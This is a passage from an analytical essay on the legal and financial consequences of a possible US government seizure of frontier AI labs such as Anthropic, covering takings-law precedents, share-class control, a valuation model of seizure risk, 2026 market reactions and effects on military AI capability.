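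The rule also covers only a fall in value caused by the planned taking. If Anthropic's shares fell because OpenAI released a better model, the shareholders would bear that loss, and they would probably bear the effect of general regulation too. During the Second World War, the Army requisitioned 760,000 pounds of pepper and paid the legal ceiling price, although the owner had hoped to sell for more once price controls ended. The Supreme Court accepted that price in 1950. A government that first imposed lawful export controls and later took the lab could argue that the lower price was the market price under existing law.

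Experts would separate these causes by comparing the lab's share price with those of similar companies on the days when officials made threats. This works badly if the threats also lower the share prices of all other AI companies, since the comparison understates the damage. Owners have no claim if the government makes threats but never takes anything, because courts treat ordinary swings in value while officials decide as a risk of owning property.

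### Control without a purchase

The government can owe compensation even if it does not acquire a company's shares. In May 1943, it seized most of the country's coal mines to end a strike. The Pewee Coal Company's managers kept running its mine, but they had to fly the American flag, post notices that the government was in possession and follow official orders. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a taking, although the company had kept its title to the mine.

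In *Pewee Coal*, the company won only $2,241.26, the cost of a wage increase that officials had ordered. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the government should generally bear the operating losses of a business it runs. The fifth, Justice Stanley Reed, limited the payment to losses that the government's decisions had caused. Shareholders of a lab under official direction could rely on the case, but they would probably have to prove which of the lab's losses came from official orders. This would be difficult if a model came out three months late after both a retraining order and a failed training run.

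Shareholders could base a more valuable claim on *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over the company's laundry in Omaha in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The lower courts awarded rent and the cost of damage to the plant. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government also owed compensation for the company's trade routes (its delivery rounds to regular customers), because the Army's occupation had kept the company from using them.

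The Court distinguished Kimball from an owner who loses land permanently and can move the business elsewhere. A lab is in Kimball's position. If the state ran it for two years, which is several generations of models, and served only government users, its commercial customers would have gone to rivals by the time the owners got it back. Under *Kimball*, the state would owe more than rent on the data centres, so even a temporary seizure would be expensive.

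The government would probably owe shareholders nothing for an order that restricted a lab without putting officials in charge. In 1942, the War Production Board closed most gold mines so that miners would move to copper mines and other essential industries. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to compensate them because the government had not occupied or used the mines. Courts now judge such restrictions by how much value the owner has lost, how far the rule upsets reasonable expectations and what kind of action the government took, and owners seldom win. A licensing order that kept a lab's best model off the market could therefore lower the lab's value by hundreds of billions of dollars without entitling shareholders to compensation.

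Whether the government must pay for a company's trade secrets depends heavily on what the law said when the company handed them over. The Environmental Protection Agency had used Monsanto's pesticide safety data to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of data that Monsanto had labelled secret and submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Using data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because the law by then explicitly allowed the agency to do so.

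Congress might use this distinction by making disclosure of training methods a condition of a licence to sell AI models. A lab that applied for a licence afterwards would have accepted the terms. But the Supreme Court limited the idea in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about growers who had to give the government part of their raisin crop. It held that selling raisins is not a special privilege for which the government can demand property. A lab could make the same argument about selling software, especially if the government asked for shares.

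### Rescue on harsh terms

Shareholders do worst when their company is about to fail. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion and demanded 79.9% of its equity in return. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the central bank had no legal power to demand the shares. But he awarded Starr no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

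In 2017, the appeals court vacated even the finding of illegality. It held that any claim belonged to AIG, so a shareholder could not bring it. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The ruling is a serious obstacle for investors in a seized lab, because a government-controlled board is unlikely to sue the government.

British shareholders fared no better when the government nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, five months after a run on its deposits. The shares were trading at about 90 pence. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and that the bank was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. The valuer therefore set the payment at zero. The shareholders lost in the English courts, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 2012. An American court might not accept assumptions dictated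 by Congress, but the AIG judge reached much the same result by asking what the shares would have been worth without the rescue.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a takeover in similar circumstances. It argues that the labs will probably never make a lasting profit, partly because customers can run free open-weight models themselves, but that their scientists and what they produce are valuable. Shareholders would receive little, because the share price would have fallen before the government acted.

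Anthropic was far from needing a rescue in late 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, although its compute commitments were several times its cash. In jhallard's story, official pressure weakens the lab before the government rescues it. Shareholders in that lab would have a better case than AIG's shareholders had, because they could argue that the government caused the collapse it then offered to save them from. They would still have to show that the pressure was part of a plan to take the company, or at least that the lab would have survived without it.

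### How Anthropic separates votes from value

The state has to buy more than half of the stock to control a company with one class of share. Anthropic has five classes, and the classes with most of the power have no claim on its profits. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October share-sale filing, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

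| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
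| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. They are meant to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

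The state would need both special shares, Class T and Class F, to have secure control. With Class T alone, it could choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If it held only Class F, it would win ordinary shareholder votes, but the trust would have picked most of the board.

### Whether the state could buy control cheaply

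Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could seize only these two shares, and bases his argument on four premises. The state may take any kind of property if it pays for it. The two shares are enough to control Anthropic. Compensation depends on the value of what the state takes, and these shares have no claim on profits. The other shareholders keep what they own and have only a weak case for payment. If these premises hold, the state might control the company for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking.

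The first premise is sound if Congress authorises the seizure, since a president acting alone would face the same objection as Truman in the steel case. The second is less certain, because at many technology companies, including Meta, a founder's extra votes normally disappear when the shares change hands. Seizing the Class F share might also prompt the founders to leave their holding company, which could start the 90-day clock. Class T does not expire, but before the share sale it could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A well-drafted statute could override such rules, but a hurried emergency order might leave the government with two worthless shares.

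On the third premise, Porcaro accepts that the price would not be zero, because controlling Anthropic is worth something. One could estimate the price from what buyers pay for control of other companies. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales studied 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries and found in 2004 that control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, but only about 1% in the United States. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that range is $15 billion to $210 billion. A court might set a lower price, since the trustees could hardly have sold their share for personal profit, or a higher one if the founders showed that a rival would have paid a very large sum to run Anthropic.

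The fourth premise matters most, because nearly all of Anthropic's value belongs to the other shareholders. Porcaro points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and that the prospectus warns investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. A takeover also would not take control from these shareholders, because they never had it. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's statement that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". The AIG ruling also helps the government, because it makes it hard for shareholders to sue over harm to their company.

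But investors had accepted the judgement of independent trustees, not that of the Pentagon. They paid $83 a share knowing that the trust might sacrifice some profit, so the price already reflected that risk. If the price halved when the government took over, the fall would reflect the separate risk of government control. *Pewee Coal* also suggests that courts look at who is running the business. Officials who used the special shares to redirect Anthropic's staff and compute would be acting much as officials did at the mine in that case, where the owner also kept its title.

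The discount therefore depends on how the state uses its control. Porcaro thinks minority shareholders in a seized company would have an easier case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before. If the government appointed new directors and left the commercial business alone, a court would probably let it pay only for the two shares. If it moved the lab to defence work and dropped its customers, shareholders could claim that the state had taken the whole business, and the government might owe hundreds of billions of dollars more, with interest, years later. A government willing to seize a lab probably intends to change what the lab does.

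Porcaro calls the legal approach novel and thinks such a seizure is unlikely soon. He expects that it would bring lawsuits and a market reaction, and notes that engineers might leave. The risk varies among other companies. A non-profit owns 26% of OpenAI's stock but appoints its entire board, so the state might try to take only the power of appointment. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes through shares worth about 13% of the company, and the government would have to pay for the shares as well as the votes.

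Porcaro also suggests that Anthropic's prospectus may have failed to warn investors about a government seizure. He is probably wrong if he means nationalisation in general, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the filing. He could still be right that the filing does not warn of a seizure at a discount. Most of the political dangers described in The Next Web's *Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted* (2026) are milder, such as investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions. A warning would protect Anthropic if disappointed investors sued it, but would not reduce what the government owed them.

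### The payments at $1.5 trillion

The example below uses an invented employee and assumes that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price of $83 a share, counting shares that it has promised but not yet issued. The $1.5 trillion is a round figure slightly above the target that Porcaro cites. The shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion, judging by the stakes listed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The public bought 980 million shares in the offering, according to Anthropic (2026).

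| Holder | Full payment at $83 | Payment after a 40% fall, at $49.80 | Seizure of the two control shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the public offering | $81.3 billion | $48.8 billion | Nothing, but they keep their shares |
| An employee who owns 10,000 shares | $830,000 | $498,000 | Nothing, but keeps the shares |
| Amazon | $160.7 billion | $96.4 billion | Nothing, but keeps its shares |
| Google | $147.3 billion | $88.4 billion | Nothing, but keeps its shares |
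| The seven founders | $138.9 billion | $83.3 billion | A court-set sum for Class F; they keep their other shares |
| Total cost to the government | $1.5 trillion | $900 billion | Perhaps $15 billion to $210 billion |

The middle column applies if the court accepts the whole fall as genuine. If the court instead found that the planned seizure caused 25 of the 40 percentage points and excluded them, the price would be $70.55 a share and the total about $1.28 trillion. Excluding the effect of a few months of threats would therefore add $375 billion to the payout, more than Amazon's and Google's stakes combined.

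The fall would hurt new investors much more than old ones. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the two companies' paper profit at roughly $260 billion, which implies that they paid about $48 billion for their stakes. At $49.80 a share, they would still receive nearly four times that amount, while someone who bought in the offering would lose 40%.

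Amazon's position is also larger than the table shows. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon holds notes that it can convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, which would raise its stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. The extra shares, roughly 1.6 billion, would be worth about $130 billion at the offering price. A government buying the whole company would have to pay for the notes too.

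Employees own their vested shares, but unvested awards are promises from the lab that depend on continued work. A court might treat the loss of those promises like the loss of Omnia's steel contract, and award no compensation. Employees would receive nothing for Class E shares, because those shares carry no economic rights.

If the state took only the control shares and the market price then fell by 40%, buyers in the offering would hold stock worth $48.8 billion, the same amount they would have received in cash in the middle column. They could sell at the lower price or wait for a recovery under a controller they had not chosen. Investors across the whole company would have lost $600 billion, and the government might have compensated them for only a small part of that loss.

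## How the risk of seizure changes what AI companies are worth

The risk of a takeover can lose investors money even if the takeover never happens. If they think the state may take control of a lab and pay less than their shares are worth, they will offer less for those shares today. A lab's seizure risk is the chance of such a takeover, as investors judge it. A seizure hurts the shareholders of one company, but the discount that investors apply beforehand can lower the share price of every lab that might be next and make it harder for all of them to raise money. The fourth premise of the self-defeat argument depends mainly on this discount.

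### Calculating the discount

Suppose a company will pay its owners C in cash next year, the payment grows at a yearly rate g, and investors require a yearly return r. If the state could never seize the company, it would be worth C / (r − g), the usual formula for a payment that grows forever. If the state could seize it, its value would also depend on h, the chance of a seizure in any one year, and k, the share of the company's value that shareholders would receive as compensation.

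Investors who hold shares worth V need a return of rV over the year. They receive C in cash, and the shares gain gV in value. On average they also lose h(1 − k)V, which is the chance of a seizure multiplied by the value the state would not pay for. The price settles where the expected gain equals the required return:

rV = C + gV − h(1 − k)V

Rearranging gives the value of the company:

V = C / (r − g + h(1 − k))

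With r at 12% and g at 9%, a company that nobody could seize is worth C / 0.03, or about 33 times next year's cash. If h is 2% and the state would pay half the company's value, the denominator rises to 0.04 and the company is worth 25 times next year's cash, a fall of 25%. If the state would pay nothing, the multiple drops to 20, a fall of 40%. If the state would pay in full, the price does not fall, because shareholders would receive what their shares were worth.

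The prospect of seizure at half compensation would cut $375 billion from the market value of a company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion, even before the government acted. If the government then seized the company, shareholders would lose half of the remaining $1.125 trillion.

The people who own shares when the risk appears bear the discount, because later buyers pay less and still earn 12% a year on average. The lab also raises less money whenever it sells new shares. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the November offering raised roughly $81 billion. The same number of shares would have raised about $61 billion at a price 25% lower.

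The size of k depends on how the government takes control. It would be close to 100% if the government bought the whole company at the market price, but could be very low if the government seized only Anthropic's two special shares or directed the lab through licences. Fear of a partial takeover could therefore lower investors' valuation of a lab more than fear of full nationalisation.

### Why fast-growing companies are the most sensitive

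The same 2% risk does much more damage to a fast-growing company than to a slow one. The table keeps r at 12%.

| Growth rate | Value with no seizure risk | Fall if half is compensated | Fall if nothing is compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 33 times next year's cash | 25% | 40% |
| 6% | 17 times | 14% | 25% |
| 2% | 10 times | 9% | 17% |

Owners of a fast-growing company are paying mostly for cash they will receive far in the future. At 9% growth, about 58% of the company's value comes from payments more than 20 years away, compared with 15% at 2% growth. A 2% yearly risk of seizure adds up to a one-in-three chance within 20 years, so investors trust the distant payments least.

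The formula needs a steady cash flow, which no frontier lab has yet. It also breaks down as g approaches r, and no company can grow at 9% forever. Investors in Anthropic are instead betting on a few years of extreme growth. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. That is five to seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to PitchBook, margins below 35% would cut the fair value by 70% to 81%, far more than the seizure risk does in the example.

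The formula also assumes that the risk lasts forever. If investors expected it to end after four years, when another president might hold office, a 2% yearly chance of uncompensated seizure would lower the price by about 7% instead of 40%. But a seizure during a war or financial crisis would come when investors' other holdings were falling, so they might also demand a higher r.

Finally, h may change with the company's value. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2006 and found them more likely when oil prices were high, presumably because governments had more to gain. Some proposals for AI labs would instead have the government act when values are low. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for taking over labs whose value has already collapsed, and explicitly rules out a generous payment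 to investors. If politicians adopted that view, a falling share price would raise h and lower k, which would push the price down further.

### When a state cannot bind itself

Economists have long studied why investors distrust government promises to leave them alone. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example. A government that wants inventions should promise inventors a patent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely. Inventors who expect the government to break its promise invent less. Raymond Vernon described the same problem in mining and oil in 1971. Host governments needed foreign companies' money, so they offered good terms at first, then imposed worse ones once the companies had invested in operations they could not move.

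The risk of seizure can deter investment in a data centre, as it can in a mine. Suppose a planned data centre would return 13% a year and investors require 12%. They will build it if they trust the government not to seize it. If they see a 2% chance each year of losing everything, they need a return of about 14% and will not build it, even if no official ever intended to take it.

The state cannot seize a lab's next model, because it does not exist yet. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall showed in 1994 that a host government may leave foreign investors alone even without an enforceable promise to do so, if it values their future investment more than what it could seize today. In their economic model, investment starts low and rises as the relationship develops. A government that wants the best AI every year has a similar reason not to seize a lab, but that reason is weaker for officials who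 expect to leave office soon or who believe that one particular AI model will decide a war.

In the United States, the constitutional duty to pay compensation helps the government bind itself, though it offers investors little protection against licensing orders.

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that labs may also accept a state stake of 1% to 5% as "political insurance". In the example with half compensation, giving away 5% of the company would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of seizure from 2% to 1.6%. The article warns that labs might also use such a stake to escape antitrust law or safety rules. A small stake would not prevent a later government from taking the rest of the company.

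British utilities are a rough example of investors pricing in a threat that was never carried out. In 2019, the Labour Party promised to nationalise the water companies and energy networks, with Parliament setting the compensation. The day after Labour lost the election on 12 December, shares in several utilities rose by several per cent, more than the London market as a whole. Some of the rise probably reflected relief about Brexit. The rest suggests that the threat of nationalisation had lowered share prices, although these companies grow slowly and the party that threatened them was in opposition.

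### How a discount could spread

jhallard expects that any demonstration that nationalisation is possible would become "a sector-wide repricing event", whichever lab the government chose. Investors in other labs would have learned something about the government, so they would raise their own estimates of h. Chip makers and cloud companies would suffer if the labs then raised less money and ordered less compute.

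Some suppliers would be exposed even without a general panic, because they have contracts with the seized lab. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces several of Anthropic's deals through other companies' filings. SpaceX rents Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. TeraWulf has let a site in Kentucky to Anthropic on a 20-year lease. The company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped making its lease payments, Broadcom could owe the lenders. A takeover would not necessarily stop the payments, since a state that wanted the lab to keep working would need the chips.

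Suppliers could also find other tenants if compute remained scarce, as Anthropic's accounts suggest it was in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in one quarter, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long contracts. An owner of general-purpose chips in that market would lose less from a takeover than a company that had built a site for one customer.

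Rival labs might even gain from a takeover. Suppose that it raised a rival's uncompensated seizure risk from zero to 1% a year. On the earlier figures, the rival's value would fall by 25%, and its cash flow would have to rise by a third to offset that. A lab of similar size might manage this by picking up many of the target's customers, but a small lab with little spare compute could not serve them. If investors saw the takeover as punishment for one company's defiance, they might hardly raise their estimate of a cooperative rival's seizure risk, and its shares would rise.

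The effects could be mixed even within one company, such as Amazon. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in one quarter. But Amazon also sells rival models and builds its own, and one analyst thought Amazon would not be hurt much if the leading lab ran into trouble.

Labs' shares can also move together for reasons unrelated to the state. PitchBook expected investors to use the profit margins in Anthropic's filing as a benchmark for OpenAI. A fall in OpenAI's value after bad news about Anthropic would therefore not show that investors feared a seizure.

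### Why published valuations differ

The predicted discount is hard to detect because published values for Anthropic differ widely even at the same share price, depending on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion issued shares in the prospectus of 10 November, or 15.93 billion including employees' options and shares promised to them. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, also counted other securities that could become shares. The largest known group is Amazon's convertible notes, which could become roughly 1.6 billion shares.

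| What is counted | Shares | Value at the $83 offering price | Value at $97, the first day's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued shares | 13.09 billion | $1.09 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Also employees' options and promised shares | 15.93 billion | $1.32 trillion | $1.55 trillion |
| Also Amazon's notes | About 17.5 billion | $1.45 trillion | $1.70 trillion |

These counts date from before Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million, so the final figures are slightly higher. The widest count is close to the figure in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). That count somewhat overstates what the company is worth, because employees have to pay to exercise their options.

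Valuations in private funding rounds normally use a wide count too, so $1.5 trillion is the fairest comparison with February's $380 billion. Investors contributed roughly $145 billion of the increase through the May funding round and the November offering, but the company's value more than tripled even without that money.

### How prices moved in 2026

Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion on 12 February, 12 days before Hegseth's ultimatum. In March, after the supply-chain designation, the company told the courts it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue in the near term. Smalera (2026) thought the main danger for investors was that commercial customers, who provided most of the revenue, would hesitate (*Anthropic's $380B valuation has a new problem*). Government contracts provide less than 1% of revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government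 Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

The dispute did not deter most commercial customers. Microsoft added Claude technology to its Copilot software the week Anthropic sued. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of customers spending at an annual rate of more than $1 million rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. Rijo reports that by the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had spent over $1 million in the previous 12 months. Large customers may have signed some of the spring contracts before the dispute, but that does not easily explain the later growth.

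Private share prices also rose. ForkLog reported in May that the trading platform Forge had estimated Anthropic's value at $1 trillion and that of OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon, at $880 billion. If investors had expected the government to punish Anthropic severely, they should have preferred OpenAI. These prices are not fully reliable. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any sale its board has not approved is void, so some buyers may have paid for shares they do not own. The funding round in late May, nearly three months after the designation, is better evidence. Investors put in about $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

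The export-control order of 12 June came closer to what investors in a frontier lab might fear, because it took the two best models away from all customers. The only direct price came from Hyperliquid, an exchange where traders could bet on Anthropic's value without owning its shares. According to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, the contract fell 3.7% to about $1,627. It had traded above $1,800 a few days earlier, so more than half of the decline happened before the order. Even if none of the 3.7% fall reflected lost sales, it would correspond to an extra uncompensated seizure risk of only about 0.1% a year on the example's figures. But traders had only about $8.6 million at stake in the contract, which is very little for a company of this size.

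In October, a disappointing third-quarter revenue figure lowered Anthropic's value on prediction markets by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. Traders on these thin markets reacted about as strongly to one slow quarter as to a government order that switched off the company's best products.

Forecasts by the company FutureSearch suggest that the order mainly made very bad outcomes more likely. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares its estimates, from before and after the order, of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing. The middle estimate rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX's successful listing had made investors keener on large technology companies. The low estimate, with a one-in-ten chance of a lower value, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It recovered to about $720 billion after the government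 lifted the order on 30 June. FutureSearch thought some of the risk would remain because investors now knew that the government could issue such an order. These figures are one forecaster's judgements, not market prices.

Bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, show a similar pattern. Struct's *Will Anthropic IPO by June 30, 2026?* reports that in early June, before the order, traders gave a 70% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, although they had bet only about $22,000. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 6 September they gave about a 60% chance of $2 trillion or more. The order evidently had not lowered their expectations for long. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on 19 November, but by every count in the table the company was still worth less than $1.8 trillion. Seizure risk might explain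 part of the shortfall, as might the slow third quarter and the worries about AI that had pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows that day.

Shares in listed AI companies showed little sign of being affected by the government's dispute with Anthropic. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 12.5% on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued the government, but Smalera attributes the fall to OpenAI and Oracle's decision to drop the expansion of a data centre in Texas. On the first trading day after the June order, shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents compute to Anthropic, rose 19.6%, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic got 90 minutes*. SpaceX had only just listed, so the rise is weak evidence of the order's effect. The Miami Herald called the movement in Anthropic's contract "a rounding error" beside the trillions of dollars invested in AI companies, but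 suggested that investors might reconsider when more labs were publicly listed.

### Whether the labs are financially fragile

In jhallard's story, political risk harms a lab because the lab has to keep selling shares. It is "far from profitability" and owes tens of billions of dollars for compute.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a stronger company with even larger obligations. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company held $131 billion in cash, almost as much as the $141 billion it had raised in total. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, mostly because an accounting rule required it to record a loss when its rising value made its notes convertible into shares worth more.

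Anthropic's compute commitments are almost seven times the cash. Mowshowitz used the October filing to estimate them at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud services and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. An amended filing on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after September, and Singh found $900.9 billion in the filing of 10 November. The estimates differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and some counts leave out leases.

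Rijo describes these payments as stretching over about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year. At that rate, $131 billion would cover almost three years with no revenue. The November offering added most of another $81 billion, and Bot Mutiny cites a report that Google, Nvidia and other suppliers had agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares at the same price. The company could therefore go without new investors for a year or two if its customers stayed. The purchase also suggests that the suppliers, who had most to lose from a takeover, did not think one was close, though they had other reasons to finance a large customer.

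A takeover would strain Anthropic's finances faster if it drove away customers than if it only frightened shareholders. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that only about $10.8 billion of future revenue was under contract in June. If Anthropic earned $68 billion a year, its third-quarter rate, and had to pay $45 billion for compute, it would have $23 billion left for everything else. Losing a fifth of its revenue would cut that to about $9 billion, a fall of 60%. The prospectus says the company must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

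A lower share price would still make it harder for Anthropic to keep its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values employees' options and promised shares at that figure before the cost of exercising the options. A 25% fall in the share price would remove $58 billion of that value. jhallard is probably wrong that Anthropic would soon run short of cash, at least after the 2026 fundraising, but a lower share price could still affect research by reducing the value of employees' pay. Labs with smaller reserves and heavier losses are more like the company in the essay.

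### Why Anthropic's value kept rising

One explanation is that investors never thought a seizure likely. Neither the designation nor the June order, which lasted less than three weeks, transferred any shares or put officials in charge of research. David Linthicum, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed during the June shutdown, expected the two sides to make up within days and then quarrel again six weeks later. Investors who agreed with him would have priced in repeated interruptions, which cost a few weeks of sales, but not the loss of the company. They may have priced in some of the risk of interruptions before February, in which case they learned little from the events of 2026.

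The other explanation is that investors did fear a seizure, but growth outweighed the risk. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. In the formula, two extra percentage points of growth cancel a 2% yearly chance of uncompensated seizure. A price of $1.5 trillion could therefore include a 40% discount on a company otherwise worth $2.5 trillion.

The ratio of price to revenue helps a little in choosing between them, because it removes some of the effect of growth. By Smalera's figures, investors in February paid about 27 times the $14 billion of revenue expected for 2026. In May they paid 20.5 times the annualized revenue that Anthropic reported, according to AllMind AI. The November value was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. The drop from 27 to 22 fits jhallard's prediction, and if seizure risk caused all of it, the formula would give an uncompensated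 risk of about 0.7% a year. But the three revenue figures are not strictly comparable, and the ratio usually falls as a company grows and has less room to multiply its sales.

The June price is harder to reconcile with a large hidden discount. There was no good news about Anthropic's growth on the day of the order to mask a sudden increase in fear, yet the contract fell by less than 4%. The market was thin, but the small fall, the quick recovery in forecasts and the rise in OpenAI's value alongside Anthropic's together suggest that investors thought a seizure unlikely. They could change their minds quickly if Congress began to debate a bill to take control of a lab.

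A future threat would be easier to study, because Anthropic's shares now trade every day and Stan reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. If the government threatened one of them once both were listed, and both share prices fell, that would suggest that investors feared for the whole sector. If the target's price fell while its rival's rose, that would suggest that investors expected customers to switch to the rival.

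## What a takeover does to defence capability

The fifth premise of the self-defeat argument is that a takeover leaves the armed forces with weaker AI, because the state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. Officials who favour control think the armed forces would gain, because they could at last use the best American models for any lawful purpose. Both could be right, because the premise concerns how capable the models are, while the officials are concerned with what the armed forces may use them for.

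### Three meanings of defence capability

People who argue about AI and defence often run together three things:

- National capability is the level of the best AI model that anyone in the country has.
- Usable capability is how good a model the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use, and for how many of their tasks.
- The national lead is how far the country's best model is ahead of the best one abroad.

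Hegseth's complaint in February 2026 was about whether the government could use Claude's abilities. He did not doubt the abilities themselves, which he praised at the same meeting where he threatened the company. An agency may be unable to use a good model because the contract forbids it, because nobody has installed it on a classified network, or because its staff do not know how. jhallard's warning is mainly about the last two.

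An invented example shows how they can move in opposite directions. Suppose Lab A's best model is five months ahead of the best foreign one, and Lab B's is four months ahead. The armed forces use only Lab A, whose terms allow four in ten of the tasks they want to use it for. A takeover raises that to nine in ten but halves Lab A's pace. Lab B either carries on as before or slows by 30% because the takeover alarms its own staff and investors. The table shows the results a year later. Model levels are in months of progress beyond the best foreign model at the start.

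| | No takeover | Takeover, Lab B unaffected | Takeover, Lab B slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 17 (Lab A) | 16 (Lab B) | 12.4 (Lab B) |
| Best foreign model | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| American lead | 5 months | 4 months | Less than two weeks |
| Model the armed forces use | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Tasks they can use it for | 4 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

The armed forces can use AI for more than twice as many tasks, but their model is now a month behind the best foreign one. If Lab B is unaffected, the country has lost little, but the armed forces don't benefit from Lab B's progress unless they buy from it too.

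The result would be different if Lab A slowed by only 10%. Its model would then reach 15.8, almost four months ahead of the best foreign one, and most defence officials would accept that slowdown in return for the extra tasks. So the fifth premise depends on how much the lab slows and on how many of the extra tasks need the newest model.

### Assured supply and the vendor's veto

The first argument for government control is that it would reduce the military's dependence on a private supplier. The Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to an April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A military that plans around one company's model risks the company going bankrupt, changing its terms or training the next version differently. A state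 that controlled the lab could decide when to retire a model and what its successor must be able to do.

Supporters of control also object to a private company limiting what an elected government may do in war, because voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

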